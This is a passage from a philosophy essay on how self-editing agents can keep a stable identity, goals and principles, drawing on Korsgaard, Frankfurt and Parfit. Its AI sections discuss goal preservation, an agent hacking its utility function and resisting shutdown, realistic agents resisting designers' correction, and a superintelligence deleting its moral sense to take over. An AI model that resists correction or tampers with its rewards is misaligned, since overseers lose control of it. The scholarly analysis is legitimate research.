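Anomaly argues that Kantian replies to Parfit fail. The first objection is that Korsgaard misreads Parfit when she accuses him of moving from facts about identity to conclusions about what we ought to do. According to Anomaly, Parfit starts from a reason people already have, to promote their own good, and asks how far into the future it reaches. He also says only that people may care less about a future self to whom they are less connected, not that they must.

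Another objection, to the argument from projects and relationships, is that neither has to hold a whole life together. A rewarding project can take a few weeks, and a meaningful friendship can last a few months. This is a bigger problem for self-editing agents than for people, because these agents' projects are among the things they can edit. If an agent is one agent because it has one life to lead, it may stop being one agent when it deletes the plans that made up that life.

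Anomaly's broadest objection concerns Kant's idea that we can regard ourselves from two standpoints, a theoretical one for explaining what happens and a practical one for deciding what to do. Korsgaard treats both as legitimate, so it seems that Pablo Picasso at 75 both is and is not the same person he was at 25. She could say that each answer is true from its own standpoint, but then nobody could say how things really are.

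Korsgaard could instead say that it is sometimes rational to hold a belief for practical reasons, regardless of the evidence. In Robert Nozick's example, a mother sees evidence in court that her son committed a terrible crime, but she may be better off not believing it. But then Korsgaard would only be advising people to ignore Parfit's theory when they make decisions, not showing that it is false or irrelevant. Anomaly adds that practical decisions depend on theoretical beliefs all the time. For example, someone choosing between two subway trains has to know where they go.

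Korsgaard has a better answer to the Picasso problem than Anomaly allows. She can say that, from the theoretical standpoint, no deep fact settles whether the two Picassos are the same person, which leaves room for practical reasons to settle it. She need not claim that they are different people from that standpoint. She compares this to how people who share a territory can make themselves into a state by adopting a way to reach decisions, without discovering any deep fact that already united them.

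Anomaly does not discuss the surgery cases, and the claim about authorship doesn't depend on lifelong projects. Parfit could accept much of that claim. He already counts forming an intention and later carrying it out as a psychological connection, and he could agree that such connections matter more than others. He and Korsgaard would still disagree about whether an outsider's edit is as good as the agent's own if it leaves the same connections in place. On that question, Korsgaard relies heavily on our reactions to stories about surgeons.

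### What an agent cannot bring itself to do

The coward has a character that can guide her choice of a cure. Frankfurt (2009) thinks a person has such a character only if there are things she cannot choose. *On the Necessity of Ideals* begins with the high value our culture places on having options. We admire societies that keep giving people more options, and we have gradually relaxed the moral limits on choice. Frankfurt doubts that more options are always better for the person who has them.

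His best-known example is a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes to sign the papers, she cannot bring herself to do it, even though she has found no mistake in her reasoning and still believes adoption would be best.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt calls such limits volitional necessities. They concern the will, since a person may have all the power and skill she needs to do something that is unthinkable for her. David Hume remarked that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Frankfurt agrees that this preference involves no logical mistake, but says that anyone who had it would be crazy. Even a person who weighed the two options and decided to spare the world would have something wrong with him, because he should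 not have needed to think about it.

Many of these limits come from love, which nobody can start or stop just by deciding to. Frankfurt thinks these limits also give practical reasoning its starting point. To work out what she should care about, a person has to know which differences are important, and she can judge that only by what she already cares about.

Frankfurt's view of norms seems to be a problem for self-editing agents. He holds that norms are objective for us only in the sense that they depend on things we can't help caring about, so an agent that could change everything it cared about at will would have no objective norms. He also claims that without such involuntary cares, our decisions would be arbitrary and our wills too empty to be autonomous. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* responds that people can form autonomous cares without them. Helm, in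 *Freedom of the Heart*, argues that the freedom to change what one cares about is central to being a person.

However, an agent that is able to edit a value may not be able to bring itself to do so. Suppose someone offers the mother a pill that would dissolve her attachment long enough for her to sign the papers. If she loves her child, she may find taking the pill as impossible as signing. A self of Frankfurt's kind could therefore survive the invention of self-editing, as long as its limits also rule out edits to those limits. The risk is that the limits rule out one large edit but allow a series of small ones. The mother might accept a pill that made her slightly calmer about hard decisions, and then another, until she could sign without ever having done anything that was unthinkable for her at the time.

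### Can principles replace limits?

A Kantian such as Korsgaard can answer that an agent that edited away every such limit would still have a self to direct the editing, provided it still identified with a principle of choice. A principle can rule out an action without making the agent unable to do it. A judge who refuses a tempting bribe on principle has directed her own conduct, even though she could have brought herself to take it.

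Korsgaard's Constitutional Model treats a person's considered judgment as her own decision, so Korsgaard would probably say that something in the mother blocked a decision she had made. Frankfurt would probably say that her inability to sign shows what she really wills. Korsgaard might reply that the mother reached her judgment without considering her practical identity as this child's mother.

Frankfurt would object that reason is too impersonal to make an agent who it is, because accepting a proof reveals nothing about who someone is. Korsgaard can concede part of this. An agent that deleted all its incentives would have nothing to apply its principle to. It needs some values whenever it edits, but these can change from one edit to the next, and none has to be one it could never give up. It must also keep the principle at least while using it, although it might later repeal it.

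Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, gives a mathematical version of the idea that something must stay fixed. Perrier represents a system's states as vectors and an edit as an operator U, which turns one state into another. A criterion of identity is a projector P, an operator that picks out the part of a state that makes it count as the same system. The criterion survives the edit if

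UP = PU

In other words, picking out that part before the edit gives the same result as picking it out afterward. When the archive agent changes only its privacy value, many of its other features can play this role. But an agent might also edit the distinctions it uses to tell its parts apart, which Perrier represents with an operator D. The agent builds its picture of itself from those distinctions, so if UD and DU differ, that picture will usually change too. Any criterion that commutes with both U and D must then also commute with UD − DU, which leaves fewer candidates. Perrier concludes that strong self-modification may undermine the persistent identity that people assume a superintelligent system would have.

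The algebra doesn't determine what counts as the agent. On a real vector space with three or more dimensions, nearly every operator U commutes with some projector besides the two trivial ones, which pick out everything or nothing. It is harder to find one that picks out something we would recognise as the agent. Korsgaard would presumably look for the principle on which the agent made the edit.

### Would an agent delete its own conscience?

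In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) applies Frankfurt's idea of identification to artificial superintelligence. She imagines a system that has acquired something like a human moral sense, including care for people, from human writing and training. Once the system controls the servers it runs on, it can delete this moral sense, so keeping it becomes a continuing choice. If the moral sense stood in the way of taking over, why wouldn't the system delete it?

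Sekatskaya compares this with a "Psychopathy Pill", which would make us stop caring about babies and perhaps even enjoy killing them. We care about babies because of how we evolved, and the pill would free us from that. She says people with a moral sense would refuse it, even if someone offered them a reward and they were certain to face no consequences. She thinks an artificial agent could refuse for the same reason, provided it is a free agent and wholeheartedly identifies with its moral sense.

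The argument depends on the agent's existing values. We refuse the pill because we care about babies now, and someone who had never cared about them would lack that reason. An agent that identified just as wholeheartedly with cruelty would have the same kind of reason to refuse a pill that made it kind. Caring about babies might also be a reason to take the pill, for example if a kidnapper threatened to kill a hundred of them unless we did.

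Sekatskaya says that a change an agent makes to itself is free only if it fits the agent's values and respects its "Personality Frame", the stable core of its reasoning abilities, preferences and higher-order goals. If the moral sense belongs to that core, deleting it could not be a free act. Korsgaard's test is looser, since it allows an agent to change drastically by its own choice.

She also argues that if developers impose values on an agent under threat of modification, the agent will treat those values as outside constraints and look for ways around them. This is partly why she wants artificial agents to have legal rights. A threat does give an agent a reason to pretend to accept the values. But Frankfurt, on whom she relies, says that people can identify with traits they did not cause, so an agent might also come to identify with values its developers chose. Hao and Ho's results also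 suggest this, though their models only answered questions about hypothetical changes.

Korsgaard would need a stronger argument to show that every agent has reason to be moral. She would have to show that even a cruel agent has a reason to take a pill that would make it kind, and that this reason doesn't depend on anything the agent already cares about.

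## Does means-end rationality stop an agent from dropping its goals?

Even philosophers who doubt that we can work out what to want by reasoning usually accept that anyone who has an end should take the means to it. This rule applies equally to cruel and kind agents, because it doesn't depend on what the end is. If it also required agents to keep their ends, an agent that could rewrite all its values would have a reason not to, whatever those values were.

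The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. Suppose an agent wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible. If it came to want something else tomorrow, it would stop calculating and end up with fewer digits. That is a loss by its current standards, so it has a reason today to make sure it still wants digits tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants paperclips or world peace.

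The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), defends the related claim that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If he is right, we can't expect a very intelligent agent to stop calculating digits of π because it realizes the goal isn't worthwhile. Goal preservation would give a self-editing agent some of the stability that Korsgaard thinks people achieve by governing themselves, but it would protect cruel goals as much as kind ones.

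### Three ways to judge an edit

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. In one version of their model, the agent acts on the world at every step and also chooses its utility function for the next step. A utility function represents the agent's goal by giving each possible history a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less, with each step multiplying their weight by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

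Let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the histories up to each step, and let u₁ be the agent's present utility function. What Everitt and colleagues call a hedonistic agent tries to maximise the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

It scores each part of the future by the goal it will have by then. The other two kinds of agent score everything by the goal they have now:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

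An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now after it edits its goal, whereas a realistic agent knows that the new goal will guide its later choices.

Suppose the archive agent's only goal is to catalogue boxes, and it will catalogue 100 if it keeps this goal. It could instead switch to a goal that gives every outcome a score of 1,000. It would then have no reason to catalogue anything, so assume it would catalogue no boxes.

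| Agent | Goal it judges by | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | 100 | 100 (wrongly) | Either |
| Realistic | Its present goal | 100 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

The ignorant agent expects to catalogue 100 boxes either way, so it has no preference. If it happens to switch, the archive gets no catalogue.

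Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it submit, in place of a move, a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would submit the command, because nothing can beat a perfect score at every step. Afterwards it would only need to make sure nobody changed the function back, which might make it hard to shut down. A realistic agent would leave its utility function alone, because if it submitted the command, its later self would no longer try to win.

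The proof that realistic agents protect their goals considers an agent that could replace itself with a version that would do worse, by the present goal, after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation at least a small chance of occurring, the replacement has a lower expected value than carrying on as before, so the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies to each later version. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave an earlier proof of a similar conclusion, but it assumed that an agent edits itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

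A realistic agent can still change itself without hindering its goal, such as by rewriting its code to run faster. It could even adopt a different goal if acting on the new one served the old one just as well. The coding agents in Liang and colleagues' experiment may have done something like this when they revised their values, if their real goal was a high score.

This kind of goal preservation can also be unwelcome, because a realistic agent would resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly specified goal. The proof also doesn't rule out other ways of cheating, so the chess agent might leave its utility function alone and tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

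Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. They measure performance by the agent's original utility function, which they assume captures what its designers want. A hedonistic agent can do very badly by that measure while doing as well as any agent could by its own. It would switch goals even if it correctly predicted its later choices, so the switch doesn't depend on a mistake about the future. We can therefore derive from the mathematics what an agent will do if it judges the future by its present goals, but not whether means-end rationality requires it to judge that way.

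### Failing at a goal one no longer has

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that means-end rationality does not require goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Omohundro and Bostrom want their argument for goal preservation to cover agents with almost any ends, so Southan and colleagues think it can appeal only to means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it still has.

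In one of their examples, Marian intends to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. On the first day she can press a button that preserves her goal. If she doesn't press it, she will lose the goal before the second day, and she knows that she will then leave the wall unfinished. Marian spends the first day painting and never presses the button, so she works towards her goal for as long as she has it. On the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, and she stops. It is hard to say on which day she was irrational.

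An obvious reply is that she was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She still meant to paint the wall, and she knew she wouldn't finish it unless she kept her goal, so pressing the button was as necessary as having enough paint. If she had poured away the second day's paint, she would clearly have been irrational when she did it.

Southan and colleagues agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of the means it will need, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian pours away the paint, she may wake up still wanting a blue wall and be unable to finish it. If she loses the goal, the wall goes unfinished only after she has stopped caring, so she can't fail at the goal while she has it. They can accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, while denying that means-rationality forbids giving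 it up.

However, means-rationality is about whether someone takes the means she sees are necessary, and she can fail to do that without failing at the goal. Suppose Marian knows she needs a ladder but leaves her only one at home, and a neighbour happens to lend her another. She finishes the wall, but leaving the ladder was still irrational. In the same way, she can be irrational on the first day even if she never fails at the goal while she has it.

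I think this reply is right about Marian as the example describes her, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to.

Whether Marian has a reason to press the button depends largely on what she wants. Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like swimming then. If Marian wants a blue wall only while she cares about it, she loses nothing by ceasing to care. But if she wants the wall to be blue however she feels tomorrow, she has a reason to press the button.

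The delay also matters, because Marian keeps her goal for the whole of the first day while allowing herself to lose it. Suppose she instead decides at noon that she doesn't want a blue wall. From then on, she has no goal that requires a button. Many philosophers read the instrumental rule as forbidding the combination of intending an end and refusing what one believes to be a necessary means. A person can follow that rule by taking the means or by giving up the end. An agent that deleted a goal at the moment it decided against it would be more like someone who changes her mind at noon than like Marian in the original example.

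An agent that deletes its goal might still have had a good reason to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes what someone has reason to do from what would be rationally coherent for her to do. Deleting a goal can be coherent and still be a mistake, but the mistake is then about which ends to have.

A realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would never change its mind in this way. It judges everything by its goal, so nothing could persuade it that the goal was a mistake. Korsgaard's agent can step back from a goal and ask whether to go on endorsing it. The argument for goal preservation is therefore strongest for agents that lack this ability, which Korsgaard thinks is what makes us agents.

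### How strong is the pull?

Even if reason doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, it might still favour doing so. Gallow tests this in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. Gallow treats her desires as a random sample from all possible desires and asks which choices they would make rational. In a one-off choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow nevertheless finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving desires, as Bostrom had suggested.

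A bias toward an option, in this sense, means only that Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if all her options were equally likely, so she may still be unlikely to choose it. Gallow also warns against inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the attempt would require too many sacrifices and would probably fail. Guarding a goal can also get in the way of achieving it, since an archive agent that spent all day checking its values for unwanted changes would catalogue very few boxes.

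Sometimes changing a goal is the best way to achieve it. Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, who wants only to press the button on her left as often as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the button on her right, and pressing the right button will make her want only to press the left. She could keep her goal by pressing the right button, but that would do nothing to achieve it, whereas pressing the left button achieves some of it even though she then loses the goal.

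Gallow's result doesn't solve the timing problem, because Sia ranks her options by the desires she has when she chooses. Southan and colleagues could ask why a failure that comes after she has stopped caring should count against her. The result does show that, for agents that judge the future as Sia does, the pull towards keeping a goal doesn't depend on the goal being sensible.

### A rule that nobody can break

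Everyone in this debate assumes that agents should take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks why they should. She argues that empiricists, who follow Hume, can't explain how this instrumental principle could guide anyone, and that rationalists can't explain how it could motivate anyone. In her view, the principle gets its authority from the agent's autonomy, as moral principles do.

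Her complaint about guidance is easiest to see if we suppose that an agent's end is simply whatever it is now pursuing. Say the archive agent sets out to ask twelve heirs for permission to publish the box of letters, but after two phone calls it stops and starts sorting photographs. On this view it hasn't neglected its end, because its end is now to sort photographs, and it is taking the means to do that. The same would be true whatever it did next, so the agent could never break the instrumental principle, and the principle could never guide its choices.

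In Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, a king who claims to rule the universe commands only what would happen anyway, such as the sunset. *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* uses the king to illustrate "normative triviality", and describes the worry that theories like Hume's suffer from it because they base an agent's reasons on its own desires. The triviality objection to Korsgaard is similar, since the norm of unity may not give a self-editing agent any guidance.

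In *The Error Condition*, Fix contrasts two kinds of principle to introduce the condition that a norm must be possible to violate. If fruit falls faster than a supposed law of gravity allows, the law is false, but if someone drives on the left along Route 66, they have broken American traffic law, which is still in force. Fix quotes Korsgaard's remark that "imperatives are addressed to beings who may follow them or not".

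Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, challenges the idea that each agent must be able to break the norms that apply to it. According to Fix, Lavin distinguishes several versions of the condition:

- On the logical version, there only has to be some kind of action that would break the principle.
- On the weak imperatival version, the agent itself must be able to do such an action, for whatever reason. Someone who misses her train because she misread the timetable would count.
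- On the strong imperatival version, the agent must be able to make a genuinely practical error, such as knowing when the train leaves, meaning to catch it and staying in bed.

Lavin objects that the strong version leaves no room for a perfectly rational being, who would always act correctly and so would have no norms to follow. He also thinks this version undermines constitutivism, which says that being able to act consists partly in being able to follow certain principles. If being able to act also consists partly in being able to break them, being an agent no longer commits anyone simply to following them.

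Fix thinks this criticism goes further than Lavin realised and applies to Lavin's own version too. In Fix's view, the mistake is to treat breaking a principle as a separate activity that an agent has the power to perform. Someone who adds 36 and 18 and gets 52 is adding badly, not using a special ability to get sums wrong. Korsgaard thinks of building a bad house in the same way.

Korsgaard's argument about ends can survive Lavin's challenge because it relies only on the logical version. If an agent's end is whatever it is now pursuing, no possible action by any agent would break the instrumental principle. We can reject that account of ends without deciding whether a perfectly rational being could go wrong.

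A better account is harder to find. *Against All Reason?* argues that an instrumental norm must be one that agents can violate but that we can reasonably expect them to follow, and that no interpretation meets both requirements. For example, Marian could easily break a rule that told her to finish the wall after she had stopped caring about it, but it isn't clear why she should follow such a rule.

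### When the means grow costly

Giving up an end is often sensible when the means are too difficult or dangerous. A climber who turns back in a storm has weighed reaching the summit against the risk to her life, and she would have kept going in light rain. Suppose instead that the archive agent deletes any end as soon as the means become at all difficult or unpleasant. It decides to phone the heirs, gets one rude answer and deletes the end. It then decides to transcribe the letters, finds the handwriting hard to read and deletes that end too.

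If the deletions are quick enough, this agent never has an end while refusing the means to it, so it never violates the instrumental principle. A perfectly rational agent would never violate it either, but it would have made the phone calls. We therefore can't tell by counting violations whether an agent does what its ends require or drops the ends it won't act on.

The principle still applies to the archive agent in a limited way, since the agent might briefly neglect an end before deleting it. But it could correct that by deleting its ends faster, so the principle would never give it a reason to pick up the phone.

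Dropping a goal at will is sometimes harmless. *Subjective functions* (2025) discusses "conditional rationality", the efficient pursuit of goals that may themselves be arbitrary, and gives children's pretend play as the standard example. A child can be a pirate for five minutes and then a doctor, and nobody thinks she was wrong to switch. But an agent that treated all its goals this way could never do anything that took sustained effort, unless the effort stayed pleasant throughout.

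Korsgaard concludes that practical reason must include more than the instrumental principle because, in her view, nobody could be required to take the means to an end if no ends were themselves required. Southan and colleagues start from a very different place, but they also think that a rule about means can't by itself tell an agent which ends to keep. They conclude that Bostrom should not expect goal preservation on the basis of means-rationality alone.

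Her conclusion may be stronger than she needs. An agent can break the instrumental principle as long as its end can differ from what it is doing, and an end set by an ordinary decision can. If a human archivist decides on Sunday to phone the heirs and spends Tuesday avoiding the phone, she has failed to do what she decided, even if nothing required her to decide it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, discusses Korsgaard's view that choosing an end involves endorsing it as a kind of law. But people can pursue ends that they think they shouldn't have, and choose the means skillfully.

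Decisions can play this role for people partly because they are hard to get rid of. On Tuesday the archivist still remembers what she decided, and she may have told a colleague. A self-editing agent might find deleting the decision as easy as avoiding the phone. It could make a second decision never to delete the first, but it could delete that one too. Korsgaard thinks an agent is held to its ends by a universal principle, which commits the agent to more than the case in front of it.

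## Can a principle bind an agent that can repeal it at will?

When the human archivist decides on Sunday to phone the heirs, she makes a rule for herself. According to an old argument, such a rule cannot bind her, because she can release herself from it whenever she likes.

Korsgaard opens her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, with a dispute over whether obligations require a sovereign. Hugo Grotius wrote in 1625 that people would have obligations even if there were no God. Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf thought moral conduct might be useful but could not be obligatory unless a sovereign required it. Hobbes also held that the sovereign himself is not subject to the law, since he can repeal any law that troubles him. In *Leviathan* he wrote that "he is free, that can be free when he will". Korsgaard makes each person her own sovereign, so if Hobbes is right, her theory leaves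 everyone free of obligations.

G. A. Cohen raises this problem in *Reason, Humanity, and the Moral Law* (1996), one of four commentaries published with the lectures. He sets out two arguments from the premise that you made a law. The first is that the law binds you, because you willed it and cannot deny its force without contradicting your own will. The second is that it cannot bind you, because you can change it at any time. Cohen finds both arguments in *Leviathan*. They can't both be valid, but he thinks there may be some truth in each.

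Cohen himself concludes that Hobbes confused being able to get free with already being free. Daniel Muñoz adopts this answer in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*. Suppose the archive agent has a rule that privacy comes first while anyone named in the letters is alive. At noon it publishes letters that name a living woman, and a minute later it deletes the rule. On Cohen's view, the agent broke its rule at noon, and the deletion doesn't change that. If it had deleted the rule at 11:59, publishing the letters would not have broken it. Cohen adds that someone who can free himself at will has no right to complain that he is unfree.

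### Releasing oneself from a duty

The philosopher Marcus Singer turned the same worry into a paradox in 1959. He thought three claims were obviously true:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

Singer held that a person who is owed a duty can release the other person from it, and that nobody can release herself from her own duty. Someone with a duty to herself could do exactly that, so he concluded that nobody has duties to herself.

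Muñoz rejects the third claim. A student who drops a class halfway through the term has a duty to attend until she signs the form, and none afterward. Someone who promised herself she would adopt a pet may let herself off when she learns how much work it would be. Muñoz also tests whether Hobbes's remark could be a truth of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊ means "it is permissible that", the remark becomes

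◊◊p → ◊p

The formula means that if it is permissible to make something permissible, then it is already permissible. Muñoz imagines a state that bans birthday cakes but grants an exception to anyone who petitions for one. A citizen who hasn't petitioned is allowed to petition, and would be allowed to bake if she did, but she isn't allowed to bake now. The formula therefore fails, and being allowed to delete its privacy rule doesn't allow an archive agent to publish while the rule stands.

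A harder question is whether such a rule gives the agent any reason to follow it. A sovereign who wants free sandwiches can pass a law that sovereigns eat for free, while anyone else would have to steal them. The existing law gives him a reason not to take the sandwiches without changing the law, but no reason to go without sandwiches. Muñoz concludes that duties people can easily waive are real duties that give them no reason to comply. He relies on a principle he calls Stability, which says that a reason against doing something can't depend on your not doing it. If deciding to harm yourself waives your duty not to, then the duty applies only when you haven't decided to harm yourself, so by Stability it gives you no reason not to.

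This would be a serious concession for Korsgaard. Her principle of choice is supposed to settle which incentives an agent acts on, and it can't do that if it only requires the agent to delete it before acting against it.

Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, thinks Muñoz concedes too much. He imagines a painter, Francis, who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother has ridiculed it, and afterwards blames himself. If destroying the painting also released Francis from his duty to himself, so that the duty never gave him a reason to spare it, it is hard to see what he blames himself for. Schaab explains the blame by saying that Francis never released himself, because releasing oneself is harder than it seems.

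Schaab draws on Yuliya Kanygina, who argues that people can waive a duty to themselves only through reflective endorsement. In her example, a medical student injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado, while a leading scientist does the same after deciding the possible breakthrough is worth the risk to her health. Only the scientist releases herself from the duty not to harm herself. Schaab's own condition concerns practical identities. If someone owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper, he can't waive that duty just because he would like to play video games, since he doesn't have that wish as a philosopher. Paul Schofield had compared duties that people can waive to handcuffs whose wearer holds the keys, but on Schaab's account people often can't release themselves.

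### What direct editing changes

People can also abandon a resolution in a second, but they can't forget it as easily. Some of the steadiness we attribute to the archivist's principle may come from such lingering memories, which a self-editing agent can delete along with the principle. We can therefore see more clearly in that agent's case how much a principle can do by itself.

To this extent, direct editing only makes an old difficulty visible. But it also threatens Cohen's answer, which needs some interval before the lawmaker repeals the law. If the archive agent runs a small program that deletes any rule as soon as an impulse conflicts with it, there is almost no interval, and the agent hardly ever breaks a rule.

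Schaab's conditions would help here, because an automatic deletion, like the medical student's injection, is not a considered release. The agent's file no longer contains the privacy rule, but the agent hasn't released itself from what the rule required, and it may be breaking a commitment it can't remember making. On this view, release depends on whether the agent endorsed the change on reflection, not on how easy the edit was.

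Deleting a whole practical identity is more puzzling. If the agent stops regarding itself as an archivist to escape what it owes itself as one, Schaab's condition seems to imply that the duty survives, because the agent didn't waive it from the archivist's point of view. But nobody now occupies that point of view, so the duty can't be waived later either. Schaab raises a similar problem for duties to one's past self. Even if the agent still has the duty, it is hard to see how the duty could guide an agent that has lost every consideration in its favour.

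Both conditions also assume that repealing a principle properly differs from merely losing it. Korsgaard needs to explain why an agent should care about the difference.

### The argument against particularistic willing

The opening section of Korsgaard's *Reply* (1996) to her commentators asks why we must will in accordance with a universal law. Her argument against particularistic willing first appeared there, and she later restated it in her 1999 paper and her 2009 book. With its assumptions spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

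1. A self-conscious agent can step back from her incentives, so she needs some basis for choosing between them.
2. She can regard the choice as her own only if she identifies with that basis, and doesn't see it as one more force inside her.
3. The basis must be a principle of choice, which treats an incentive as one of a kind and so applies to other cases of that kind.
4. Someone who willed particularistically would choose in this case with no commitment about any other, so she would have no principle of choice.
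5. She would therefore have nothing to identify with except the incentive she was acting on at the moment.
6. In that case there would be no agent distinct from the incentives, only a series of unrelated impulses.
7. So particularistic willing is not a kind of willing at all.

If the argument works, it limits what Hobbes's sovereign can do. He can repeal a law, but if he makes and repeals laws on every impulse, he has never legislated. The same would be true of an agent that dropped its rules whenever it wanted something else.

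Smith (2005), in *Willing and Normativity*, a blog post defending the argument, points out that someone who adopts a different maxim for every situation is not necessarily willing particularistically. She may still be willing universally, if she thinks the situations differ in ways that matter. A particularistic willer would have to be completely absorbed in a single impulse, without seeing it as an example of anything.

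A commenter on Smith's post describes wanting a dessert at a party and eating it without thinking about any other dessert, and correcting misspellings while thinking only about the one word. These seem to be ordinary actions. Korsgaard doesn't have to say that the eater thinks about future desserts, though, because someone can have a commitment without thinking about it. If an editor corrects "recieve" on page 3 and deliberately leaves it on page 4, we expect her to have some explanation, and she would probably expect it of herself. The dessert example is less favourable to Korsgaard, because someone who eats one slice of cake and turns down an identical slice the next day may have nothing to explain beyond not feeling like it.

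The commenter also asks why a person couldn't just be a collection of impulses. Someone like that might be fickle, but she would still be a person. Korsgaard's sixth step rules this out only if we already accept that an agent must stand apart from her impulses. That is how it seems to the agent while she is choosing, but it is less clear that she must stand apart from them when we describe her from outside.

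### Revising a rule and dropping it

An agent can commit itself to other cases and still change its mind. Korsgaard calls the maxims of an autonomous agent "provisionally universal". Nobody can think of every case in advance, so someone who adopts a maxim as a law knows that a new case might show it isn't universal. If she is committed to revising it when that happens, she has more than a rule of thumb. In Garnett's example, a just person who has made a promise discovers that the world will end unless she breaks it. She doesn't have to keep the promise, but she must think that the danger would justify anyone in her position in breaking it.

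Suppose the archive agent receives a second box of letters, and the living woman they discuss asks it to publish them. The agent changes its rule so that privacy comes first unless the people named consent. This is evidence that it has revised its principle rather than dropped it, because it has found a relevant difference between the two boxes and will apply the new rule to the next one. It is further evidence if the agent would also have published the first box had the people named there consented.

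If the agent publishes the second box only because its wish to publish is stronger that day, it has dropped the rule for no reason. It could hide this by adding an exception for boxes that arrive on rainy Tuesdays. Any two cases differ, and an agent that can edit its standards of relevance can always treat one of the differences as relevant. A rule with a new exception for every box would still be universal in form, but it wouldn't commit the agent to anything.

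We can't detect this trick by reading one version of the agent's rules, since an exception for rainy Tuesdays might be sincere. We have to see what the agent does on the next rainy Tuesday. If it then decides the weather doesn't matter and adds an exception for blue boxes, it was never committed to the earlier exception. An agent's history of edits is therefore better evidence of whether it has principles than its current list of them, though even a long history can leave room for doubt.

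Option (c) for the archive agent was to rewrite its values case by case to fit whichever impulse was strongest. An agent with no principle could do this, acting on its strongest impulse with each box and changing its values to match. So could an agent with a standing policy of acting on its strongest impulse and rewriting its other values to match. Both agents might publish one box on Monday and seal a similar one on Tuesday, and their stored values might match each other's on both days.

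Only the agent with the policy can make a mistake by its own standard. If it seals a box because it has misjudged its impulses, and then finds that its wish to publish was stronger, it has a reason to reopen the box. The agent without a policy has no such reason, because it followed its strongest impulse without trying to. Writing the policy in a file wouldn't turn the second agent into the first if the sentence never affected what the agent did.

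Korsgaard's argument applies only to an agent without a policy. *Reassessing the Foundation of Korsgaard's Approach to Ethics* quotes a passage in which she counts even a "wanton", who acts on the desire of the moment, as having a law. Hobbes's sovereign could therefore meet her requirement by sticking to a single rule of repealing any other law as soon as it troubles him.

### Is a principle just a general desire?

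Garnett doubts that the argument succeeds even against an agent without a principle. He questions the step from needing a basis for choice to needing a principle. Korsgaard says that if we don't identify with a principle, we see it as a third force that happened to join the winning side. But people can also identify with a higher-order desire, a desire about which desires to act on. A man who wants to be moved by his kinder impulses, and who identifies with that wish, doesn't feel like a spectator when it prevails and could regard the resulting action as his own.

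Korsgaard might answer that any desire, however general, is only another force in the agent, and that the agent would notice this after reflecting longer. But as Garnett points out, people can step back from principles too. Unless Korsgaard can show that principles are protected from this, a principle of choice may be just a higher-order desire with general content.

This would not matter much if the desire had to be general, since a settled wish to act on kind impulses also covers other cases. But Garnett sees no reason why the desire must be general. In Frankfurt's example, a mother can't bring herself to sign the adoption papers. She may want to act on her desire to keep this child without wanting anything about other mothers, or even about another child of her own.

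In a footnote, Korsgaard considers whether someone could keep herself distinct from her incentives without general principles, by saying of each in turn, "I am the one who acts on that incentive." Korsgaard calls this mental pointing and thinks it fails. If the person can't describe the incentive as an incentive of some general kind, "that incentive" can only mean the one she is acting on now. The person is then thinking only that she is acting on the incentive she is acting on, which is true whatever she does.

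Garnett answers that someone who wills only particular things can still think in general terms, because they can recognise a thing as a member of a kind and still want only that thing. A child knows that his blanket is a blanket, but he doesn't want another one, even one exactly like it. In the same way, the mother can think of her desire as a desire to keep a child without siding with all such desires.

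The footnote works even less well for the archive agent, which might keep its values in a numbered list. The agent could then say, "I am the one who acts on entry 12," without describing the value. This would be informative because it could have acted on entry 9 instead.

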